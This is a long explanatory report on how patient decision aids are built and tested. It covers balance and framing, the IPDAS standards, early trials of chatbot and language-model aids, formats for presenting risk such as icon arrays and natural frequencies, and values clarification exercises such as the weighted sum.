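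A randomized trial can show that an aid changes people's choices, but it's harder to show that the aid steered them. Vromans and colleagues describe a US trial with 76 women who had newly diagnosed breast cancer. It compared usual care alone with usual care plus an aid built around one woman's story. Women who used the aid were more likely to prefer a mastectomy. They also knew more and were clearer about their values. Perhaps better-informed women wanted mastectomies more often, or perhaps something in the story pushed them toward it. A comparison with usual care can't separate these explanations. To do that, researchers would need to give people two versions of the same aid that differ in one feature.

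The order and framing of the facts can matter as well. Writers have to put one option first, and they can describe the same risk as 5 women in 100 whose cancer returns or 95 in 100 whose cancer doesn't. Neither figure is neutral on its own, so IPDAS recommends giving both. Some aids don't try to be neutral. *Decision aids for thrombolytic therapy in acute ischemic stroke* scored nine aids on clot-dissolving treatment, which can cause bleeding in the brain. One of them, a "positive-information-prioritized manual", met the criterion for describing benefits but failed the one for describing harms.

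Developers usually test for balance by asking readers whether the aid seemed balanced. In the ten studies that Abhyankar and colleagues found, between 16% and 96% of readers thought so. The figure was at least 70% for aids that set out the options side by side and at most 57% for the others. The ten aids covered different decisions, so the layout may not explain the whole difference. Abhyankar and colleagues also warn that a table can seem balanced when its content isn't. Susan, for example, could have read an even-handed comparison of lumpectomy and mastectomy and rated it balanced.

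Funding gives some authors a reason to steer patients toward one option. IPDAS 5.0 makes it essential to report who paid for an aid, but avoiding money from anyone who gains or loses by the patient's choice is only an enhancing criterion. A drug company could therefore pay for an aid that compares its own drug with surgery, and the aid could still meet every essential criterion if it was balanced and named the company clearly. Disclosure helps a suspicious reader, but it doesn't show her where the aid is slanted. One of the nine researchers who reviewed balance had received reimbursements from companies that develop decision aids and from a drugmaker's scientific affairs division. She declared this properly, but readers can't tell whether it influenced the review.

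In *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration*, IPDAS says that aids don't advise people to choose one option over another. Critics reply that patients arrive with biases from misinformation or local medical habits, and that a neutral leaflet leaves those biases in place. They argue that an aid may sometimes put a neglected option first, or tell patients what others with similar goals chose, to bring them back to a balanced view. Abhyankar and colleagues also set out the opposing case, that writers can address common misconceptions in a separate section and keep the comparison even. Where one option is clearly best, as with childhood immunization, a persuasive leaflet may be fine, but its publishers should call it a health promotion tool.

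The opposing case is more convincing for preference-sensitive decisions. A nudge has to assume which way readers lean, which varies from place to place. In Rapid City, where the main surgeon didn't offer lumpectomy, an aid that put lumpectomy first might have corrected a bias. In Elyria, where nearly half the patients already had breast-sparing surgery, the same aid could have pushed women who wanted a mastectomy away from it. A fact that corrects a mistake, such as the one about survival that changed Joan's mind, helps patients in both towns.

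There is a similar disagreement about whether to include the option of doing nothing. It would be odd to offer it to someone with a broken hip. Abhyankar and colleagues suggest explaining what would happen without treatment even when the aid doesn't present this as a reasonable choice. That seems right, and the National Cancer Institute would have needed only a few more lines to do it in its comparison of breast operations.

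### Aids from language models

Language models can write patient materials much faster than people can. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Generative AI* (2025), leaflets on coronary heart disease took 14 hours to write by hand, 0.62 hours with ChatGPT and 0.78 hours with DeepSeek. Unlike decision aids, though, these leaflets had no options to compare, and drafting is only one part of making a decision aid.

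Chatbots mostly get general medical information right. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* reports on 110 answers that five public chatbots gave in May 2026 to patients' questions about surgery and blood vessel disease. All but three of the answers got the top score for agreement with guidelines. But the answers were hard to read and gave patients little to check them against.

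Giving advice on a patient's own case is harder than answering a general question. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for a joint disease that begins in childhood. The tool used o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, to turn a patient's history and stated preferences into treatment advice. Three specialists rated its output for 10 real cases and found it acceptable for safety in 97% of ratings, for appropriate treatment in 70%, and for factual consistency in 60%.

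A patient would struggle to spot these mistakes. In three of the five cases with the lowest scores, the tool recommended methotrexate, a standard arthritis drug, because it had worked before, but the specialists noted that it had worked in combination with a second, stronger drug. In the other two, the tool recommended stepping up treatment when the specialists would have waited.

The checkers also disagreed with each other. They gave matching verdicts on factual consistency only a third of the time, which was no better than chance. When they wrote their own recommendations, any two specialists chose the same treatment in at most one case out of ten, so the tool's 10% match with each of them is only weak evidence against it. Barbaric and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-5 score the output. Its scores were generally higher than the specialists', but it gave two cases the lowest safety score,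 which none of the three specialists had done, because details of dosing and monitoring were missing. Models newer than o3 probably make fewer mistakes, but they won't settle questions on which the specialists disagree.

Under the IPDAS position, a tool that recommends a treatment isn't strictly a decision aid. Barbaric and colleagues rated their tool on their own four scales, and there seem to be no published IPDAS scores for aids written by a language model. Reviewing one would be awkward because IPDAS raters and Washington's medical director both examine a fixed, dated document, whereas a tool like this writes a new one for each patient. An evidence center could approve the model's sources and a sample of its output, but nobody would have checked the page that a particular patient reads.

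The randomized comparisons so far are few and give mixed results. Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton (2026), in *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation*, assigned 125 patients with prolapse, incontinence or similar problems to use ChatGPT-4o before their visit, after it, or not at all. Decisional conflict, a questionnaire measure of feeling uninformed or unsure about a choice, did not differ between the groups immediately or three months later. It was low to begin with, which left little room for improvement. The patients also asked the chatbot whatever they liked, rather than working through a structured comparison of treatments.

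A more structured tool, which uses a predictive model rather than a language model, did better. *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, by Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, tested this aid, which predicts each patient's risks and benefits from knee replacement, in a trial of more than 200 people. LER Magazine's *AI "Digital Twins" Help Patients Make Smarter Decisions About Knee Surgery* reports that patients who used it had better decision quality, less regret and better knee function than patients who received only educational materials. The closest test of a language model against an ordinary decision aid is Sun Yat-sen University's *Effectiveness of an Interactive Consulting System to Enhance Patients' Decision-making*, which compared a chatbot with a booklet for people considering cataract surgery. That trial is complete, but its results don't appear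 to be out.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), by Google researchers, tested a chatbot that helps patients prepare for a doctor's visit. Patients felt better prepared, and the researchers judged the guidance safe. But how helpful people found the guidance was independent of its clinical quality, so a patient's satisfaction with a tool like this is a poor guide to whether its medical content is right.

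## How decision aids present the chances of benefit and harm

A decision aid can mislead even when all its numbers are correct, because the same result can look large or small depending on how the writers express it. Suppose 2 in 100 people with a certain condition have a stroke within ten years, and 1 in 100 do if they take a particular drug. The following descriptions of this result are all correct.

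| Form | The same result |
|---|---|
| Absolute risks | 2 in 100 have a stroke without the drug, 1 in 100 with it |
| Absolute risk reduction | 1 percentage point, or 1 fewer stroke per 100 people |
| Relative risk reduction | The drug "halves the risk", or cuts it by 50% |
| Number needed to treat | 100 people must take the drug for ten years to prevent one stroke |
| 1-in-x | 1 in 50 without the drug, 1 in 100 with it |
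| Positive frame | 98 in 100 avoid a stroke without the drug, 99 in 100 with it |

### "Halves the risk"

The relative risk reduction is the absolute reduction divided by the starting risk, which here is (2 − 1) / 2, or 50%. A drug that lowered the risk from 40 in 100 to 20 in 100 would also have a relative risk reduction of 50%, but it would prevent twenty times as many strokes. A patient who reads only that a drug "halves the risk" can't tell which of the two it is. With the first drug, 98 of every 100 people would have avoided a stroke anyway and one has a stroke despite the drug, so 99 people take it for ten years without benefit.

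*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher et al., 2025) collected 17 findings comparing how relative and absolute risk reductions affect what people intend to do. In 14 of them, people were more inclined to act after seeing the relative figure, and in the other three the difference was not statistically significant. *Current Challenges When Using Numbers in Patient Decision Aids* (Trevena, Bonner et al., 2021) reports that doctors are also swayed by relative figures, and that printing the starting risk beside the relative figure doesn't solve the problem.

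The effect is worse when writers mix the two forms. Trevena and colleagues cite a review of US guidelines on cancer screening and prevention, many of which gave benefits as relative risks and harms as absolute risks. A leaflet on the stroke drug could do the same by saying that the drug halves the risk of a stroke and causes serious bleeding in only 1 in 100 people. Few readers would notice that the drug causes as many serious bleeds as it prevents strokes.

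*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) found weak evidence that people pick the most effective of several treatments more easily from relative reductions, probably because the differences look bigger. But someone weighing a drug against its side effects needs to know how much it helps, which a ranking doesn't show.

The number needed to treat does include the starting risk, but it's a poor choice for a decision aid because patients have trouble understanding it. The evidence on how it affects their choices is also confusing. Trevena and colleagues say it makes people overestimate a treatment's effect, whereas Benda and colleagues found that it usually made people less willing to accept treatment than other formats did.

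### Denominators, time frames and words

Readers can easily compare "2 in 100" with "1 in 100", but "1 in 50" and "1 in 100" are harder to compare because the denominators differ and the larger one belongs to the smaller risk. According to Benda and colleagues, there is strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily from rates with a fixed denominator than from 1-in-x figures. Bonner, Trevena and colleagues report in *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* that the 1-in-x form also makes risks seem higher, by a small but consistent amount.

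The reader also needs to know what group a percentage refers to. Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, describe patients whose doctor tells them that the antidepressant fluoxetine carries a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Some think this means 30% of their own sexual encounters will go badly, but the doctor means that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients on the drug have a problem. An aid avoids this mistake by naming the reference class, which is the group that a risk refers to.

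Time frames can cause similar trouble because risks add up over the years. Joan's grid gave the chance of her cancer returning within 12 years for both operations. If it had used a five-year figure for lumpectomy and a 12-year figure for mastectomy, lumpectomy would have looked safer than it is, because the cancer would have had less time to return. Bonner and colleagues recommend a single time frame for all options and outcomes. They give less guidance on which one to use, since few studies compare, say, five-year risks with ten-year risks. But the choice can matter. In one experiment, people thought help with quitting smoking worked better when they saw its one-month results than when they saw its twelve-month results, by which time more of the quitters had relapsed.

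Words such as "common" or "rare" spare readers arithmetic, but people read very different numbers into them. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten randomized trials of written information about side effects and found that verbal descriptions led people to overestimate the risk. Leaving out the chances may also raise concern. In an experiment reported in *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, women who saw no probabilities for hormone treatment after breast cancer rated the risk at 7.3 on average, and women who saw them in a picture rated it at 6.4. The format made no significant difference to their hypothetical decisions.

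It's less clear whether to write "10%" or "10 in 100". *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* (2024) recommends always using counts out of 100 instead of percentages, while Bonner and colleagues accept either. In experiments, people seem to calculate better with counts, but in one large study they answered questions about the difference between two risks better with percentages. Some people, especially those less comfortable with numbers, also see a risk as higher when it appears as a count. A developer can reasonably choose either form but should use it throughout, because giving benefits in one form and harms in the other could bias the comparison.

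### Gains and losses

For the stroke drug, the positive frame makes the benefit look trivial (98 against 99) and the negative frame makes it look substantial (2 against 1). Trevena and colleagues report that people often prefer the safer option when they read about chances of survival, and are more willing to take a risk when they read about chances of death. This effect varies in real clinical situations, so developers can't predict how a one-sided aid will influence a particular patient.

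IPDAS recommends giving both the positive and the negative frame, and the negative one may be more useful. In one experiment that Benda and colleagues rate as highly credible, people identified the best treatment more often when they saw the percentage of patients who died than when they saw the percentage who survived. People who saw deaths, survival and the relative reduction together also did better than those who saw survival alone.

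### Pictures of the whole group

An icon array is a grid of small figures or squares, usually 100, with the people affected in a different color. For the stroke drug, one grid would have two colored figures and the other would have one. A bar chart with a scale that stops at 2 would show one bar twice as tall as the other, which gives the same misleading impression as "halves the risk." The grids avoid this by also showing the 98 or 99 people who don't have a stroke.

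Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that graphics showing only the people affected make differences in risk look larger and make people more eager to act. They found less evidence that graphics showing the whole group improve on well-presented numbers. Adding such a graphic to a pair of absolute risks generally didn't change people's impression of the effect, although it helped them calculate the difference. People tended to prefer bar charts. Color and style seem to matter little, since neither affected how people perceived or remembered a ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke in *Icon Arrays für die medizinische Risikokommunikation*.

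The arrangement of the icons matters more. Grouping the colored ones in a block makes them easy to count, while scattering them shows that nobody knows who will be affected. *Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks* (Zikmund-Fisher, 2012) tested whether animation could do both. The participants, 4,198 American adults from an online panel, imagined having thyroid cancer and choosing between two equally effective radiation treatments. Both caused fatigue in 11% of patients, but the first caused mouth and throat problems in 16% and the second in 14%, so the second was clearly better. Each participant saw the risks in one of ten displays, eight of them animated. Results for four of these displays follow, with participants divided by how comfortable they said they were with numbers.

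| Display | Chose the better treatment (less / more comfortable with numbers) | Knew which treatment caused more mouth and throat problems (less / more comfortable) |
|---|---|---|
| Still, grouped | 74% / 85% | 47% / 65% |
| Grouped, icons appearing one at a time | 75% / 86% | 55% / 70% |
| Still, scattered | 72% / 77% | 45% / 56% |
| Scattered, reshuffled when the participant pressed a button | 73% / 68% | 35% / 49% |

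No animation did significantly better than the still, grouped picture on any measure, and most did worse on at least one. Animation hurt the performance of people comfortable with numbers the most, and Zikmund-Fisher suggests that they normally count the icons and that the movement interfered. Participants also gave the shuffling displays low ratings. Patients with a real diagnosis might concentrate harder, and one moving picture might distract less than two side by side. But even with the still picture, a quarter of the people less comfortable with numbers chose the worse of two treatments, compared with the half expected from guessing.

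Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024), in *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, reviewed 24 studies of moving or interactive graphics, including spinners, slide shows and grids that people click to reveal who is ill. They found no strong evidence that these work better than still graphics. Some did better than plain numbers, but the benefit may have come from having a picture at all.

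### The risk that was already there

Side effects are also hard to present because people often have the same symptoms without the treatment. Suppose 13 in 100 people feel sick on a drug and 10 in 100 feel sick on a placebo. A reader who sees only the first number will attribute all 13 cases to the drug. The total risk format shows two grids, one with 13 colored icons and one with 10, and the reader has to subtract. The incremental risk format uses a single grid, with 10 icons in one color and the 3 extra cases in another. People worry less about side effects when they see the incremental format, and Benda and colleagues rate the evidence for this as moderate.

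*When Does the Incremental Risk Format Aid Informed Medical Decisions?* (Tiede, Ripke and colleagues, 2020) found that the incremental format was at first harder to understand than total risks, even though it does the subtraction for the reader. The study gave 99 people recruited online real data on aspirin, ibuprofen and paracetamol, and tested them immediately and two days later. Among the 69 who completed both tests, those who saw total risks got 78% of the answers right on average, compared with 65% for those who saw incremental risks.

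In a second experiment, 222 people answered questions about invented drugs over eight rounds. The incremental format again did worse at first on exact numbers. By the end it had caught up on those and was ahead on questions about the overall meaning, such as which drug was best. Tiede and colleagues conclude that the format is promising once people are used to it. But most patients look at a decision aid only once or twice, so the first-round results seem a better guide to how it would perform in a clinic. Until incremental grids become familiar, two ordinary grids with the difference written underneath are probably safer.

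### What a positive test means

Screening adds another difficulty, because the reader has to combine several probabilities. Take a disease that 1% of people have, and a test that detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result to 9% of people without the disease. If someone tests positive, how likely is it that they have the disease? Many people would guess about 90%. The correct calculation uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for working out how likely a cause is once its effect has appeared:

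(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 9%

The same problem is much simpler when stated as counts. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 without it, about 89 also test positive. So about 98 people test positive, and 9 of them have the disease, which is again about 9%.

The two versions contain the same information, but the 90% and 9% don't show how large each group is. The 90% applies to the few people who are ill and the 9% to the many who are well, so the reader must multiply each by the size of its group before combining them. The counts already include that step, so the reader only has to add 9 and 89 and work out what share of the total is ill. Fewer steps should help, and *Effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* reports that people give worse answers on problems that need more steps, whichever format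 they use.

Counts of this kind are called natural frequencies, and they must follow one group of people through each stage. "1 in 100 are ill, 90 in 100 of the ill test positive, and 9 in 100 of the healthy test positive" also uses counts but starts again with a new 100 each time, so the reader still has to multiply. Confusion over the term has made the research look more contradictory than it is. In 2011, a Cochrane review concluded that people understood natural frequencies better than probabilities, while an article in a leading medical journal reported that they were not the best way to describe the benefits and harms of treatment. In *What are natural frequencies?*, Gigerenzer, who helped introduce the term, traces the disagreement to different definitions.

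Natural frequencies, which state chances as counts, help people solve Bayesian reasoning problems, but most people still fail. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a pooled analysis in which 24% of people solved such problems from counts, compared with 4% from probabilities. Weber and colleagues found that many people who failed had turned the counts back into probabilities. A decision aid can avoid this problem by calculating the answer for the reader, as Bonner and colleagues recommend. The counts are still worth including because they show why so many positive results are false alarms.

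Format also affects how accurate people think the test is. Doctors sometimes use the likelihood ratio, which compares how often ill and healthy people test positive. In this example it is 90% divided by 9%, or 10, which sounds impressive even though nine out of ten positive results are wrong. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a trial with 329 people, participants found natural frequencies easier to understand than odds and likelihood ratios, but judged the test to be more accurate when they saw the ratios.

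Some of the nine people whose disease the test finds may never have become ill from it, which is called over-detection. Trevena and colleagues describe a trial of a mammography aid that estimated over-detection at 19 per 1,000 women screened over 20 years and explained how it differs from a false alarm. Women who saw the estimate understood over-detection better.

### Which advice is firm

The current IPDAS advice on numbers comes from expert reviews that did not search the research systematically. Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025), in *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, checked the 35 IPDAS recommendations against a systematic review of 316 papers. They found strong support for using graphics that show the whole group, keeping denominators the same, and avoiding verbal terms, 1-in-x figures and relative risks. Nothing in the review contradicted the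 IPDAS advice, but the evidence for much of it was incomplete.

Zikmund-Fisher also helped write the IPDAS advice, so this wasn't an outside check. Two consistent, highly credible findings can be enough for a "strong" rating, which is a modest standard. Many of the experiments also asked people what they would do in an imaginary situation. Still, the firm recommendations agree with the arithmetic, which would be a good reason to follow them even if there were fewer experiments.

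The advice on labels is much less settled. Patients may not know whether a 9% risk is high or low, and words such as "poor" or "excellent" helped less numerate people use ratings of hospital care. But labels can also sway decisions. In one study, people told that their breast cancer risk was above average were more inclined to choose preventive treatment than people told that theirs was below average, although the risks were equivalent. In a preference-sensitive decision, the patient has to decide whether 9% is acceptable, so calling it "low" makes that judgment for her.

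Researchers also don't know how best to show that a number is uncertain. Bonner and colleagues urge caution with ranges because people find them unsettling and hard to understand. That may be why IPDAS 5.0 made ranges optional.

### What every format takes for granted

All these formats start from a count of what happened to a group of people, so "2 in 100" is a good estimate of a reader's own chance only if she resembles that group. The figures on Joan's grid are a reasonable guide for her because they came from women who had the same operations for early breast cancer. They would be a worse guide for Susan, whose heart failure might kill her before the cancer could return.

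Developers can narrow the group to match the reader's age or other illnesses, but a narrower group contains fewer people and so gives a less reliable number. An icon array shows that chance determines which people will be affected, but it can't show how uncertain the estimate of how many will be affected is.

The shopkeeper's forty-step plan is untested, so no such count exists for it. Someone might have records of other shops changing payment providers, and an aid could use those if the shops and steps were similar enough. Without such records, no format can show her how likely the plan is to go wrong.

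## How decision aids help patients weigh the options

A patient can understand every number in a decision aid and still not know what to choose. Joan's grid listed the recurrence risks and recovery times for both operations, but she had to work out for herself how much each mattered. Developers build values clarification methods into decision aids to help patients do this. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) divides these into implicit methods, in which patients only read or think, and explicit methods, in which they do something, such as fill in a worksheet or have a structured conversation.

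An implicit method describes life with each outcome in enough detail for the patient to imagine it. An aid on breast surgery might explain what it is like to go to a clinic every weekday for six weeks, or to have a reconstructed breast with little feeling. A clear table of benefits and harms also counts as an implicit method, so almost every decision aid has at least that. Patients have to do very little, but nobody can tell whether they have weighed anything.

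### Explicit methods

Daniel, an invented patient, has torn a cruciate ligament in his knee. *Decision aids to prepare patients for shared decision making* uses this injury in one of its experiments because it can be treated with either surgery or intense physiotherapy. Here is what Daniel would do in some of the explicit methods that Witteman and colleagues list.

| Method | What Daniel does |
|---|---|
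| Pros and cons | Lists the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment, or marks the ones that matter to him |
| Rating scale | Marks how important each feature is, for example from 0 to 10 |
| Ranking | Puts the features in order of importance |
| Allocation of points | Divides a fixed budget of points among the features |
| Discrete-choice experiment | Chooses repeatedly between made-up treatments, such as good relief with a slow recovery or fair relief with a quick one |
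| Time trade-off | Says how many years of life he would give up to avoid living with the bad knee |
| Standard gamble | Chooses between living with the bad knee and a gamble that brings either perfect health or immediate death |
| Social matching | Watches several characters make the decision and picks the one most like himself |

Rating scales are easy to fill in, but they let people say that everything is important. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* reports a survey of about 800 family practice patients who rated statements about care in serious illness. Living as long as possible and being as comfortable as possible both had a median rating of 10 out of 10, though the two often conflict near the end of life. Some patients' ratings also had little connection with the treatment they said they would want.

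The other methods make people give something up. Daniel can't rank relief and recovery both first, and if he divides a fixed number of points between them, giving more to one leaves fewer for the other. In a discrete-choice experiment, he doesn't have to say how important relief is, because the researchers estimate it from his choices. The time trade-off and standard gamble suit grave illnesses better than knee injuries, since few people would give up years of life or risk death to treat a torn ligament.

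### The weighted sum

All these methods leave Daniel to work out which treatment his answers point to. Decision analysis does that step for him. In its simplest form, he gives each feature a weight, the weights add up to 1, and each treatment gets a rating on each feature. A treatment's score is the sum over all features of weight times rating:

score = (weight₁ × rating₁) + (weight₂ × rating₂) + …

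Suppose that surgery rates 8 out of 10 for relief and 3 for ease of recovery, while physiotherapy rates 5 and 8.

| | Relief | Ease of recovery | Score with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 8 | 3 | 5.6 + 0.9 = 6.5 | 4.0 + 1.5 = 5.5 |
| Physiotherapy | 5 | 8 | 3.5 + 2.4 = 5.9 | 2.5 + 4.0 = 6.5 |

Surgery scores higher if Daniel puts a weight of 0.7 on relief, but physiotherapy scores higher if he gives both features equal weight. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the weights.

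Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 mean that Daniel would give up about 2.3 points of ease of recovery for one more point of relief. Surgery scores three points higher than the alternative on relief and five points lower on ease of recovery. Asking him "How important is relief to you?" is therefore a poor way to get a weight, because the answer depends on how much the treatments differ in relief. If both relieved pain equally well, relief wouldn't affect his choice, even if it mattered more to him than anything else.

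The two treatments tie when the weight on relief is 0.625. At 0.6, physiotherapy scores higher, 6.2 to 6.0, even though Daniel still cares more about relief than recovery. Few people could confidently say whether their own weight was 0.6 or 0.65, so a good aid would show Daniel that the result is close.

The formula also assumes that a strength on one feature can always make up for a weakness on another, which is wrong for someone with a deal-breaker. If Daniel is self-employed and would lose his business during a long recovery, no amount of extra relief makes surgery acceptable, and he should rule it out before adding anything up.

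### Which exercises help

Two of the most common exercises, pros and cons lists and rating scales, don't seem to help people choose the option that fits their values. Witteman, Julien and colleagues (2020), in *What Helps People Make Values-Congruent Medical Decisions?*, tested eleven strategies in six online experiments with nearly 6,700 American adults, who all faced the same imaginary decision. The main outcome was values-choice congruence, the match between what a person says matters most and the option they choose. Pros and cons lists and rating scales lowered decisional conflict, so people felt better about their choices, but they did not improve congruence. Strategies that used a mathematical model to show people which option fit their answers did improve it.

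Witteman, Gavaruzzi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier review, *Effects of Design Features of Explicit Values Clarification Methods*. They looked at 20 evaluations and judged that the most promising feature was showing people what their answers implied. The finding was tentative because only three of the evaluations had measured congruence. It was also unclear why the feature would help. Seeing the result might simply reassure people about a choice they had already made, or it might help them discover what they prefer, as people sometimes do when they notice whether a coin toss pleases or disappoints them.

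The 2021 review by Witteman and colleagues is the largest of the three. From 30,648 records, it found 33 articles with randomized trials of 43 explicit methods. In the eleven trials that could be pooled for congruence, about four fewer people in every 100 made a choice that conflicted with their stated values when they had an explicit exercise than when they had an implicit one or none (95% confidence interval two to six). This is the effect of the exercise alone, not of a whole decision aid. Decision analysis did better than the other types of explicit method.

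A difference of four in 100 is worth having if the exercise takes a few minutes, but the result relies heavily on imaginary decisions. The pool also includes the 2020 experiments, so the two findings are partly based on the same evidence. The advantage of decision analysis may also be a little circular, as Witteman and colleagues acknowledge. If an aid asks Daniel for his weights and tells him that surgery fits them, and researchers then check whether his choice fits his weights, they are testing him on an answer he has just seen. When the review compared all methods that show people what their answers imply with all those that don't, the difference was not significant, which fits poorly with the earlier finding.

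van Til, Peay and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification*, are more cautious. They searched up to April 2023 and found 50 studies of exercises that measure preferences numerically, of which only 13 were experiments. They call the evidence on effectiveness limited and mixed, and say that complexity was a problem for users. In one trial that the earlier Witteman review describes, people with arthritic knees took two hours over an aid with such an exercise and one hour over the aid without it. Their decisional conflict also fell less.

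### Checking whether a choice fits

To measure congruence, or whether a choice matches a person's values, researchers first have to decide what those values imply. Suppose Daniel gives relief a weight of 0.6 and chooses surgery. If researchers look only at the feature he weights most, his choice matches his values, because surgery gives more relief. If they use the weighted sum, it doesn't match, because physiotherapy scores higher.

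In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) asked 282 people with a current or past diagnosis of a different cancer to imagine choosing between surgery and precise, high-dose radiotherapy for early lung cancer. Before choosing, one group ranked six features of the treatments, another compared 12 pairs of made-up treatments, with a computer choosing each pair based on their earlier answers, and a third did no exercise. The odds of making a choice that matched their values were more than twice as high for people who did the paired comparisons as for those who did no exercise.

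But Yılmaz and colleagues measured the groups differently. They took the most important feature from the computer's estimates for people who did the paired comparisons, and from a ranking for everyone else. The no-exercise group filled in that ranking only after choosing. Some of the gain could therefore come from how they measured it. They call their measure a proxy and advise caution, and they added it after designing the study.

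The same trial shows why researchers can't just ask people whether their values are clear. The group with no exercise scored 82 out of 100 on feeling clear about what mattered to them, and the paired comparisons didn't raise that score. Participants may have felt clear simply because they had read some information.

Cut-off points are also a problem. *Effectiveness of a decision aid for patients with depression* compared patients' scores on two attitude scales with the treatment they intended to have, using the midpoint of each scale as the cut-off. Only 38% of patients counted as making a matching choice, with no real difference between those who used the aid and those who didn't. *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* found only one study of this outcome, in which 94% of participants made a matching choice with the aid and 93% without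 it. Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the measures, since the midpoint of a scale is an arbitrary cut-off, though people may also find screening decisions easier than choosing a treatment for depression.

Some measures also include the outcome of treatment. *Patient-Centered Measures of Goal Concordance in Geriatrics and Palliative Care* identifies four components that measures draw on: what the patient prefers, the treatment they had or intend to have, how well the two align, and how far the patient got the outcome they wanted. The last component depends on luck as well as judgment. If Daniel chooses surgery for good reasons and gets an infection, his choice was still congruent despite the bad result.

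### Do people have preferences to find?

A deeper objection is that people may not have an existing preference to measure. Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein argue in *Making Better Decisions* that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. In one experiment, people would pay $10 for a medicine that got rid of a migraine. Those who first saw $1.90 would pay $3.20 on average, and those who first saw $19 would pay $17.80. An irrelevant number should not have changed their answers if they had known what migraine relief was worth to them.

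Medical preferences are just as easy to shift. Johnson and colleagues describe a study in which 63 men judged the possible outcomes of prostate cancer treatment twice, with a rating scale and with a time trade-off. Researchers entered both sets of answers into the same decision model. Switching methods changed the recommended treatment for 21% to 52% of the men, depending on the assumed severity of the cancer. Only two men ranked the outcomes in the same order both times. Medical training doesn't solve the problem, because in a similar study of heart disease the recommendation changed for 60% of physicians.

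The exercises that decision aids use also affect what people say matters most to them. The earlier Witteman review describes a trial in which 920 adults considered bowel cancer screening. Reducing their risk was the most important feature for 70% of those who rated and ranked the features, 49% of those who did a discrete-choice experiment and 55% of those who only read a balance sheet. The trial assigned people to the three groups at random, so the exercise itself must have produced most of the difference. But the groups did not differ in which test they preferred, which suggests that people's choices can be steadier than the reasons they give.

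One reply, from Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, is that people build specific preferences out of more basic values. Daniel may have no settled view on how many points of recovery to trade for a point of relief, but he knows that he wants to play football with his son. Epstein and Peters (2009), in *Beyond Information*, add that preferences are probably stable in familiar situations such as a cold, and unstable when the stakes are high and the patient can't imagine the outcomes. Most preference-sensitive decisions about cancer are of the second kind.

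Johnson and colleagues accept the objection and conclude that if the setting shapes the preference, designers should build settings that shape it well. A habit with a 1% chance of killing someone each year sounds tolerable to many people, but over 30 years the risk is more than 25%. Someone who has seen both figures will form a different and better-informed preference than someone who has seen only the first. Johnson and colleagues also suggest making a treatment the default where the evidence strongly favors it. Epstein and Peters think that kind of steering is a problem in preference-sensitive decisions, partly because doctors haven't examined their own biases.

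Epstein and Peters would rather have the doctor help the patient build the preference. The doctor can describe the options in more than one way, mention that other people see a 10% risk differently, and help the patient distinguish a first reaction from what life would be like in the long run. A patient may be horrified by the idea of a colostomy (an opening in the belly that drains the bowel into a bag), although most people who have one report a high quality of life. These conversations can make patients less sure for a while. This makes decisional conflict a doubtful measure of success, as a low score may mean only that the patient hasn't noticed the trade-off.

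The objection means we can't treat Daniel's 0.7 as a measurement of something that was already in his head. It also weakens congruence as a test, because an exercise that creates both a set of values and a matching choice will score well. The exercises may still be useful. Leaflets, a doctor's tone of voice and a talk with a sister shape preferences too, so there is no untouched preference for an aid to spoil. A better test is whether people are still content with their choice later. In a trial with 156 men who had early prostate cancer, an exercise of this kind reduced regret, but only after they had lived with the decision for a year. That is only one small trial, but it is better evidence for the exercise than any score taken on the day of the decision.

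### Features that nobody listed

The weighted sum includes only features that someone has listed and rated in advance, so leaving out a feature has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. Suppose Daniel dreads a general anesthetic, and avoiding one is added as a feature with a weight of 0.2. His other weights shrink in proportion to 0.56 and 0.24. Surgery rates 0 on the new feature and physiotherapy rates 10. Physiotherapy now leads by 6.7 to 5.2, whereas surgery led by 6.5 to 5.9 before. An aid without the new feature would have ranked surgery first, with a precise-looking score.

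Letting patients add their own features solves half of the problem, because someone still has to rate the treatments on those features. Daniel can easily rate the two treatments on anesthetics, but if he adds "being able to kneel at work in ten years", he needs a figure from a study that followed people for ten years and asked them about kneeling. Without one, nobody can rate the treatments on kneeling, even if he knows how much weight to give it. The shopkeeper would have the same problem, because nobody has rated the agent's plan on the things she cares about.

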